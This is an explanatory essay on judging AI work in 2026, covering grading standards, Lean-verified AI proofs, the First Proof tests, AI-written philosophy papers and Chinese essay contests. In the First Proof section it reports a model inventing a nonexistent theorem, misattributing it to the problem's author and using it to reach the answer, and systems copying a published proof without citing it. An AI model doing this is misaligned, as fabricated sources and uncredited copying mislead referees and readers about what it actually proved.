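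Hong graded the November test by hand, and no model passed any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So two models with nearly the same benchmark results can differ a great deal on real work, at least at one small organisation.

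Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would have no reason to revise it. The problem was different in the shadow evaluations, where the agents' own reviewers recognised that the papers were poor but the agents failed to act on it.

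The top score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. Changes in the tasks or the grading could explain part of the increase, but the remaining gap may not last long. Epoch's staff also had a personal interest in the answer, since they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs.

### Good enough, or better than the alternative

Hong's graders applied an absolute standard by judging whether each piece of work was good enough to use. The law professors who compared answers mainly made a relative judgment about which of two answers they would rather give a student. The same work can pass either test and fail the other.

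A judge who has to choose between two bad reports will still choose one, so AI can win most of its comparisons without producing anything usable. But if a specialist's report is always slightly better than the AI's, the AI's win rate is 0%, even if all its reports are good enough to use.

Two tests from 2025 produced very different results. In GDPval, the best model did at least as well as a professional in nearly half of the comparisons. But when Scale AI tested whether AI agents could complete freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of them. Newer models have made both figures out of date. The difference in how the work was judged explains only part of the gap, because the freelance projects were also more complex, and more than a third of the failed ones had files that were missing, cut short or otherwise unusable.

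An average score can also hide how strict an absolute standard is. Suppose a task has ten rubric items, and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It will meet all ten only

0.82^10 ≈ 0.14,

or 14% of the time. At 65% per item, the figure is about 1%. In practice the items aren't independent or equally difficult. A model might meet the same eight easy ones every time and never meet the two that require judgment, in which case it would score 80% and never pass.

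AI work that fails can still save time. If a report takes an employee eight hours to write, and the AI's version takes one hour to check and three to repair, the employee still saves four hours. If the faults are hard to find, as with the pilot experiment, checking could take longer than doing the work from scratch. Pass rates and win rates don't measure this, so graders would have to time the repairs.

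The main weakness of an absolute standard is that somebody has to decide where to set it. The data-centre analyses, for example, met the standard for a contractor's work but not for an employee's. Two graders can agree about which of two papers is better and still disagree about whether either should pass. Comparing the AI's work with someone else's avoids this problem, but the result depends just as heavily on whose work is chosen for the comparison.

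The results also depend on which tasks are included. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They disclosed this, but the models failed every task partly because the researchers had removed one they could do. If testers keep removing such tasks, the models could go on failing everything on the list while taking over more of the job. Counting the removed tasks as passes would give a fairer picture.

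## Mathematical papers with computer-checked proofs

Even expert graders can misjudge a paper, but in mathematics a computer can check whether a proof is correct. People still have to judge whether the result matters and whether the paper explains it well.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that verifies arguments written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. The author states a theorem in Lean, using definitions that ultimately rest on a few axioms, and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the steps before it.

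For example, consider the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, a number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. So if *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, the proof must give a whole number whose double is *a* + *b*. That number is *k* + *m*, and the kernel confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). An author who can't fill in a step can write "sorry" in its place, but Lean then flags the proof as incomplete.

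The kernel checks every proof the same way, no matter who wrote it or how long or ugly it is. This matters for proofs like the one of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, whose 17.4 million lines are too many for anyone to read. Programmers have also written several independent kernels, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one.

*Historias de la IA* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, compares Lean with Nick Katz, the colleague who checked Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Katz also knew which theorem Wiles meant to prove, whereas Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has left a condition out of that statement, Lean can certify the wrong theorem. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

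### A five-page paper by Claude

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with "Claude, Anthropic" as its author. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

An operator moves every point of a space according to a linear rule, such as a rotation. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator moves each of its points to a point in the same subspace. A rotation in three dimensions has two such subspaces, the axis and the plane at right angles to it. In a space with complex coordinates and finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant line.

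The problem asks what happens in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that still has lengths and angles. Does every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor, have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space? A closed subspace is one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. (The Hilbert space must also be complex and separable, which means that a countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to all the others.)

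The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, because Claude built an operator that has no such subspace. Human experts had argued the opposite. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew it after someone found a gap within days. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to find counterexamples in more general spaces, posted another proof that the answer was yes, but other mathematicians never validated it. Without Lean, readers would have had two papers with opposite conclusions and might have needed months to find the mistake.

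According to a note in the paper, an internal Claude model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and helped Claude improve the writing. Claude also drew heavily on another AI's work, having read, nine days earlier, a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result solved an easier problem about hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces that stay invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator can therefore have ordinary invariant subspaces but no hyperinvariant ones.

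Both constructions assemble an operator from finite blocks. OpenAI's construction separates the blocks using projections that commute with the operator. The image of such a projection is an invariant subspace, so this method could not have solved the harder problem. Claude's construction instead links copies of the same block through small perturbations. This looks like a real idea, though it builds closely on recent work, as human mathematicians' ideas usually do.

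### Checking the formal statement

Anthropic's Lean proof has no missing steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The company acknowledges in its own files that no machine has checked that the Lean version matches the paper, and lists some differences. For example, the Lean proof uses a weaker kind of limit than the paper does to obtain the operator. The final theorem is the same, but Lean has checked only the Lean version of the proof, so an error in the paper's five pages of prose could have gone unnoticed.

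*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check. The auditors traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition and found that the statement expresses the Hilbert-space problem. They also ran the proof through three independent checkers, which all accepted it.

The auditors then deleted the word "closed" from the statement to see whether the proof still worked. It failed, as it should, because the theorem is false without that word. For any nonzero point *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x* and the points obtained by repeatedly applying the operator *T* (*Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on) form an invariant subspace that is never the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Somebody has to read the formal version carefully because changing one word can make a famous theorem false.

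No detailed expert review of the paper's writing seems to have appeared in the first few days. But the mathematician Cătălin Badea quickly published a self-contained explanation of the construction, which suggests that the five-page paper was too short for many readers. This is only weak evidence of bad exposition, because mathematicians also write such guides to important papers by humans.

### Correctness, importance and explanation

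AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and in December it disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. Mathematicians had cared about these problems for decades, so nobody needs a panel to judge the results' importance. Most theorems have no such history, and Lean can't show whether they are important because it only checks that their proofs are correct.

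OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, shows how hard it can be to judge the importance of many mathematical results at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. The model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. The results covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI had drawn up that list. Leech and colleagues judge at least three results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

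Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and after four days nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Many experts were impressed by more than the number of results. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that OpenAI's model had used a favourite trick of his to solve two completely different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". His reaction is fairly strong evidence of insight, because he knew the technique better than almost anyone and had not seen it used in those ways.

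The more common complaint is that AI proofs are hard to learn from. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»*, summarises a *Quanta* article in which Jordana Cepelewicz describes AI answers as correct but opaque and expects mathematicians to spend much of their time translating them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do many new things. A Lean certificate doesn't give them that understanding. That lack of understanding would matter less if AI models could apply the ideas themselves, an alternative Aaronson mentions without much enthusiasm.

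A correct result can also come with almost no explanation. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about maps defined by polynomials. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified it by the next morning. An explicit counterexample shows that a conjecture is false, but it may give no hint of why, or of what is true instead. But only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so this can't be the main reason people find AI proofs opaque.

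Anthropic has treated correctness and explanation as separate tasks. In August 2026, it published Claude's paper on a result about the Riemann zeta function, along with a formal proof and a note that stated the argument more concisely (Anthropic, 2026). Claude later revised the paper to make the proof clearer.

Famous successes are also weak evidence of how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AIs $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the others settled none. The test needs no graders, but an AI that finds a proof and runs out of money while formalising it gets no credit. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) deals with the same selection problem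 by sampling human mathematicians' conjectures at random.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on questions they have answered but whose answers they have not yet published. AI therefore can't look up the answers, and the organisers know that proofs exist. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such questions with encrypted answers in February 2026 (*First Proof*, 2026). They gave the public a week to try them and did no formal grading. OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), but nobody could tell how much people had helped with the entries.

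The second batch was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and dropped two problems after preliminary tests with AI. The contributors wrote down beforehand how hard and how novel their own solutions were. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving them 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them.

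The grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. Of 39 solutions, 17 passed, including five graded essentially flawless. Together the systems solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness (a program that calls a model many times), did best. It solved six problems and missed another because of a technical fault.

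These grades mostly measure correctness, because the organisers told referees to give any correct, comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. On one problem, three systems passed by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places so closely that even the labels were the same. Two didn't cite him at all, which would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. By the organisers' tally, at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions had missing or wrong references.

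The referees' comments on the writing were mixed. One said that a flawless proof followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another solution was correct, but the referees agreed it was too badly written to publish. But referees found one solution by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a new method that gave a stronger intermediate result than the authors' proof.

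AI solutions also tended to spell out routine steps and rush through difficult ones. In one case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it. Lean would have rejected this proof, since citing a theorem that doesn't exist leaves a gap. Human referees have to find such gaps themselves, and even a correct AI proof can be hard to check. One referee of an essentially flawless solution found its technical arguments so intertwined and poorly motivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

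Nature concluded that the models fell short of top mathematicians, but the test had no human comparison group. The organisers only accepted problems that humans had already solved, and those solutions had taken anywhere from a few hours to several months. A mathematician given all ten problems, each from a different field, would probably solve very few in a day.

### Scoring the writing separately

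For the third batch, in October 2026, referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a system that declined to answer got zero. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Anthropic's Siege declined five of the ten problems.

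| System | Main model | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. Of the two harnesses built on GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil did better than the model alone and the other did worse, so the software around a model can hurt as well as help. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the model alone.

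The other scores were lower. First Proof (2026) reports that referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and in four of GPT-6 Astra's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition. Since it had solved nine of the ten problems, the referees considered at least two of its correct solutions badly written. The referees knew all the solutions came from AI and didn't score the human proofs alongside them, so the results can't show whether mathematicians write any better.

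First Proof also doesn't test whether AI can choose important problems, because people chose them all. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues think that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them.

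## Philosophy papers and the question of who wrote them

Philosophers have no equivalent of Lean. An argument can be valid and still start from a premise that half the profession rejects, so people have to judge it. Philosophers disagree about whether the text is enough for that or the judge should also know who wrote it.

The question of who wrote a philosophy paper became pressing in 2026, when journals were receiving many AI-written papers. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), an editor of *Bioethics* for 25 years, attributes a steep rise in submissions to AI drafting. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) calls the quality of AI-generated submissions dubious but expects AI to drive a significant share of philosophical research eventually.

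In the comments on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the editor Kenny Easwaran said he had suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written, and only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Another editor, Daniel Greco, said he had not yet seen a good AI-written submission. Bad writing is one of the things that makes an editor suspect AI, so both could have missed a good AI-written paper, and their reports probably make AI look worse than it is.

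### An article written mostly by Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The only listed author is Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

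Goldstein was open about this. According to Svensson's *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (2026), he mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments and wrote a report on how they had worked. Jason Brennan, the journal's editor-in-chief, explained in an email that Claude couldn't be a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow it.

Goldstein says his goal is to discover "new, important truths", and he thinks using AI well produces more of them. Brennan called the publication an experiment. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes the editor as saying that journals might need to require more prominent disclosure in such cases, and that readers' arguments could inform the policy. By late September, Goldstein's post about the article had more than 340 comments. Svensson reports that many critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsily written, though she doesn't think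 this problem is new in philosophy.

Eleven days after that post, Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported the journal's new policy. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent.

This reasoning would apply even if AI papers were excellent. A hiring committee that reads a brilliant article under a philosopher's name learns little about the philosopher if Claude wrote it. So the ban doesn't show that the editors thought the article was bad.

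### What a supervised article can show

The article is good evidence that an expert working with Claude can produce work that a leading journal will publish, but much weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

The main problem is that a reader can't tell which of the article's strengths are Claude's. Goldstein found the thesis, and finding one that is new, defensible and worth defending may be the hardest part of writing a philosophy paper. Even if defending a thesis is harder, Goldstein also developed some of the arguments and removed some of the mistakes. A hiring committee would have the same trouble with a PhD student who had only published with a heavy-handed supervisor. To test this, referees could score Claude's first draft and the published version without knowing which was which. The gap between the scores would show roughly how much Goldstein's supervision had added.

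The acceptance is also hard to interpret because the editors knew how Goldstein had produced the article and hoped to start a debate. They might have accepted a paper they would otherwise have considered borderline, or they might have been stricter than usual because they must have expected critics to go through every line.

This was also only one article. It would help to know what Goldstein could have written himself on the same thesis in the same hours. If his own version would have been better, Claude saved him time but lowered the quality.

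### Two essay competitions

Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions several efforts to measure how well AI can do philosophy, including a September 2026 study. Two competitions will soon add many more essays to the evidence.

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore organised the AI Philosophy Competition, which Daily Nous announced on September 1 in *Testing AI’s Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Easwaran and Greco. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods.

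The other competition is a one-off pilot by the Marc Sanders Foundation, which already runs a prize in the philosophy of mind. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the new prize permits AI assistance, which the usual one bans. Each is worth $20,000, and the winning essays will appear in the journal *Analytic Philosophy*.

| | AI Philosophy Competition | Sanders pilot prize |
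|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the essay | Most of the writing, with some human guidance | Optional |
| What the judges know | Every essay is mainly by AI | Essays must not reveal any AI help |
| Record of who did what | A report on the method behind each essay | Authors disclose AI use and prompts, on their honour |
| Human work for comparison | None | Any essays entered without AI help, and the usual prize |
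| Timing | Results due at the end of January 2027 | Entries due at the end of February 2027 |

The first competition will show which AI essays the judges like best, but not how those essays compare with human ones, unless the judges comment on that. Chalmers and Greaves know what a publishable paper looks like, so their opinion would be useful. But they will know that AI wrote every essay, and the winner will be the best of however many people submitted.

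The method reports may be more informative than the ranking. A prize-winning essay produced with a one-line prompt would be better evidence of unaided ability than Goldstein's article. If people chose the thesis and threw out weak drafts for every winning essay, the competition will mostly have repeated his experiment. These comparisons depend on accurate reports, and an entrant who wants the AI to look impressive has a reason to play down their own part.

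Weinberg thinks the Sanders pilot partly aims to compare philosophers who use AI with philosophers who don't. Comparing the two winning essays would be a poor way to do that, because there is only one of each and stronger philosophers may prefer one of the prizes. The organisers could do better by comparing scores within the pilot after judging, since some entrants may not use AI and the judges won't know which ones. But a philosopher who works without AI has little reason to enter the pilot when the usual prize pays the same.

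The pilot also counts very different kinds of help as assistance. An essay qualifies as assisted if AI contributed to any argument, distinction, objection or piece of evidence, or did a significant share of the writing. An essay with one objection from Claude would therefore be in the same category as one Claude wrote entirely. The organisers could separate these by reading the prompt histories.

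Hiding AI help may not work for long either. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a preprint on whether leading models can identify the author of a single text. The models could often distinguish human from AI writing, and sometimes identified the person who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 56% of private peer reviews. A Sanders judge could therefore undo the blinding by pasting an essay into a chatbot, and the organisers would struggle to stop them.

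Judges can also change their standards as AI improves. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions and gave interviews over three years. They increasingly recognised AI's formal competence, but they also drew a sharper line around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standards unfairly or learned not to be misled by fluent prose, and the study is too small to settle which. A competition could check whether its judges' standards had shifted by including a few human essays that they had scored years earlier, as long as they didn't remember them.

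### The case for judging the text alone

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. By "excellent" they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. They leave open whether AI can write such a paper yet. They reason that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, and that a paper's source doesn't affect how well it serves that purpose.

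Eva and colleagues' main example is Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He explains this in a cover letter, but the referees and editors accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish the paper. They think the same would be true if Bob had produced the text by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

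The example is convincing only because it assumes that the paper is excellent. Given that, knowing who wrote it adds nothing. Real editors have to judge a paper's quality from the text and two or three reports. If they learned that it came from a falling laptop, they would be sensible to check again for a subtle mistake. So the example shows that authorship doesn't make a paper better or worse, but authorship may still be a clue to how good the paper is.

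Eva and colleagues also consider what happens when Bob applies for a job against Maria, who has a slightly weaker publication record but wrote her papers while awake. They reply that this is a problem for hiring committees, since editors don't normally consider how a publication will affect someone's career. That is true of individual decisions, but Lazar's point was about the whole system, so the reply doesn't answer it. If philosophers can easily share good AI papers elsewhere, a journal loses little by excluding them and keeps its value as a credential. Both sides could accept that the excluded papers are excellent.

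A related dispute is about who benefits from a good paper. In the Daily Nous discussion, Greco compared philosophy to cancer research, where it would be perverse to block a cure just so human researchers could keep looking for one. Daniel Groll replied that patients can benefit from a cure they don't understand, but a philosophy paper helps only people who can appreciate it. He also thinks people acquire this ability mostly by doing philosophy themselves. His argument is a good reason for people not to hand all of philosophy over to AI, but it doesn't give a judge a reason to mark down a particular AI paper that readers do understand.

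### Authorship as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. He agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reprints a passage in which he says that an expert's authorship provides such evidence, even if an AI could have produced exactly the same words.

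This may sound odd, since the same words should be equally good. A simple calculation shows why he could still be right. Suppose that one in five human submissions is good, compared with one in 25 AI submissions, and that a referee recommends 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. After one favourable report, the chance that a human paper is good is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5,

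or 50%. For an AI paper it is

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. The referee has said the same thing about both papers, but an editor should be much less confident in the AI one.

The gap shrinks with more evidence. After three favourable reports from independent referees, the chances are about 94% and 73%. This helps resolve a disagreement among the commenters on Schwitzgebel's argument. Dale Miller suggested that once *Ethics* has published a paper, it matters less whether a human wrote it. Grumpy Logician replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, so the author still matters. Both could be right, depending on how reliable the referees are. If fluent AI prose fools all the referees in the same way, three favourable reports won't be much better evidence than one.

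The calculation also depends on the assumption that AI submissions are usually worse. Schwitzgebel makes this assumption when he says that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. It is plausible for 2026, and Easwaran's dozen papers are consistent with it. But if AI papers became better on average than human ones, the same reasoning would favour the AI papers. The argument can't settle whether AI matches experts, because one of its premises is already an answer to that question.

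Another difficulty is that a famous author's name is also evidence that a paper is good, yet many journals hide names from referees. Schwitzgebel mentions this parallel himself, using the example of David Chalmers. A defender of his view could say that journals hide names to be fair to unknown philosophers, and that an AI has no claim to the same fairness. That seems right, but it also means the argument supports favouring known experts more than it supports favouring humans in general. Miller points out that it is unclear how much a reader should prefer a paper by a human they have never heard of.

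Schwitzgebel has a second argument that depends less on how capable AI is. Experts who write their own prose choose each word, guided by sensitivities they may not know they have, but they can easily let an approximate word stand when they approve an AI draft. This worry applies to Goldstein's article because he approved a lot of prose he hadn't written. Researchers could test the claim by giving philosophers AI drafts of their own arguments, with a few subtle distortions added, and counting how many distortions they catch.

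Trust matters to readers too. One commenter said they used to assume that a difficult passage by a human would make sense if they worked at it, but they had no such confidence in Claude's prose. Before language models, eight thousand words of coherent philosophy also showed that somebody had cared enough to write them.

An author who takes responsibility for an AI text can restore some of this trust. Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* objects to Gunkel's paper because the paper's note on the process disclaims responsibility for the text. Eva and colleagues would require every AI submission to have a human sponsor who checks it and vouches for its quality. One rule they suggest would bar sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year. A philosopher who gives up that chance probably thinks the paper is good, so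 their support would be a useful signal even to someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's first argument.

### Whether the process is part of the work

Some philosophers go further and hold that how someone produced a piece of philosophy is part of what there is to judge. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, defends a cautious version for ethics. Loi argues that philosophers disagree about what ethical inquiry even is, and that on two well-established views the finished text isn't enough:

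- Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe facts. Loi infers that there is no truth to check the text against, so what matters is how the author formed and tested their commitments.
- A tradition that runs from Socrates through Kierkegaard and Nietzsche ties philosophy to the person doing it. Nietzsche called every great philosophy an involuntary autobiography.

Loi concludes that anyone who judges only the text takes a side in an unsettled dispute without saying so. Loi therefore argues that authors should document how they used AI, so that readers can apply their own standards. Loi had AI models draft passages of the paper and archived the full record.

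The appeal to expressivism is the weaker of the two. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn have worked hard to explain how people can reason about moral claims and call them true. An expressivist can criticise a text for inconsistency or for ignoring a good objection without knowing how the author wrote it. The second view makes the author matter, but referees reviewing an anonymised paper by a human can't see whether the author lived by the argument either, and few people think this makes their reviews worthless.

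Loi asks only for disclosure, not a ban, which is a more modest conclusion than the premises might suggest. Disclosure is hard to object to in a published paper, because a reader who cares only about the argument can skip the record. In a test, however, people may rate the same text differently once they learn that an AI wrote it. Judges could avoid most of this problem by scoring the text before reading the record.

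Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, takes a stronger position. He points out that philosophers have argued about subjects such as free will for millennia and will never agree on a "pile of truths". He thinks that philosophy is closer to literature than to science and that it expresses a particular person's outlook and voice, so the source of the ideas is crucial.

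One commenter replied that this picture leaves out philosophy's successes. Philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms, but the question became part of physics when people could answer it. Another, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that even without final answers, philosophers accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why. That involves testing many versions of a theory against many objections, which AI should be good at.

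These replies rebut the claim that philosophy makes no progress, but Kaufman could give up that claim and keep his main point. Some readers do want to know what another human being thinks. For them, no AI paper could replace a philosopher's, however well it did in a blind comparison. A better model wouldn't change this, because it depends on what those readers value. But an AI paper could still be as good as a philosopher's in its arguments, which is all most referees try to assess.

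### Journals that exclude AI papers

Several journals now restrict AI-written work. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that *Ethics* doesn't allow AI as an author. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI hasn't contributed to their papers' content, style or citations.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* bases its policy on a conception of philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons" and aimed at understanding, not just at generating truths. Authors must declare all AI use, and referees see the declaration. The more a paper relies on AI for its arguments, examples or summaries, the more likely the editors are to reject it without review. They describe the policy as precautionary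 and expect to revise it.

These rules make journal acceptance a poor test of AI's ability in philosophy. Journals may now reject a paper, however good, if its author discloses that AI wrote it, and if the author hides this and the paper is accepted, nobody will count it as a success for AI. Amos Wollen, in a post linked by Weinberg (2026) in *Mini-Heap*, says that some authors in philosophy journals already use AI in their writing without disclosing it.

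Loi expects the most important papers to have the least reliable disclosures, because their authors have the most to lose. Many of these authors won't mean to deceive anyone, but they may be unsure what counts as "substantial" help, forget how much AI shaped an early draft, or compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever ChatGPT writes. Eli Alshanetsky, commenting on Schwitzgebel's argument, warns that without a way to verify authorship, journals have to rely on pledges and referees' hunches. Referees may then trust familiar names more, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent.

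## Experiments on the judges: labels, guesses and disagreement

If journals can't verify who wrote a paper, referees will keep guessing, and their guesses may change their verdicts. Referees can also disagree about a paper even when they agree about who wrote it. Several recent experiments tested judges by comparing their scores or changing what they knew about a text.

### Two essay contests in China

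In spring 2026 the School of History at Nanjing University launched a contest for history essays written with AI, and nearly 900 undergraduates from across China signed up. According to Nanjing University School of History's *Would You Tell Your Supervisor If AI Wrote Half Your History Paper?* (2026), entrants had to disclose their sources, their prompts and the AI's responses. Some students submitted a few pages of records for what was nearly a one-click essay, while others submitted more than a hundred pages of AI dialogue for an essay of little more than ten.

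In Nanjing University's "I Use AI to Write History" essay competition, more than 50 experts and an AI system scored the essays independently, and the organisers averaged the two scores to rank them. The median score was 80 from the experts and 86 from the AI, and the two sets of scores correlated only weakly (紫牛新闻, *南京大学“我用AI写历史”论文竞赛结果揭晓*, 2026).

The AI judge's generosity matters less than the weak correlation, because adding six points to every essay doesn't change the ranking. Generosity would matter in a contest between human and AI work if the judge were generous only to the AI work, as AI reviewers of research proposals seemed to be. The Nanjing results can't be used to check for this, because all the essays were supposed to involve AI.

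The weak correlation may partly reflect disagreement among the experts, who differed by more than 20 points on 38 essays (18% of the total, which implies about 210 essays). If half of the variation in the experts' average scores came from the essays and half from who happened to mark them, even an AI that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with those scores. A fairer test would compare the AI's agreement with one expert to a second expert's agreement with that same expert. Anyone could run this test once the organisers release the scores, as they have promised.

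The organisers gave a "most controversial" prize to the two essays with the largest gaps between the experts' scores and the AI's. One, on what the decoration on a Western Han bronze drum reveals about folk culture, got a high score from the experts and a low one from the AI. The scores were reversed for the other, on the Ming army's use of firearms in Annam, in what is now Vietnam. Wang Tao, who started the contest, suspects that the AI rewarded formal qualities such as structure and citations, while the experts cared more about historical thinking and whether the essay had a real question. That is plausible, but two essays chosen for their extreme scores are weak evidence for it. Averaging also hides such disagreements, because an essay with 95 from one side and 65 from the other ranks level with one that got 80 from both.

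East China Normal University in Shanghai had gone further in September 2025, with a call for papers on education that required an AI as first author. Humans could only collaborate and check the work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Turing Test* that the call drew 724 valid submissions in half a year. Zhang Zhi, one of the organisers, told 樊 (2026) in the interview *靠论文爬台阶的学术评价体系正在崩塌* that human and AI reviewers agreed about 75% of the time on very good and very bad papers. The agreement surprised him because he had assumed that AI models couldn't make value judgments.

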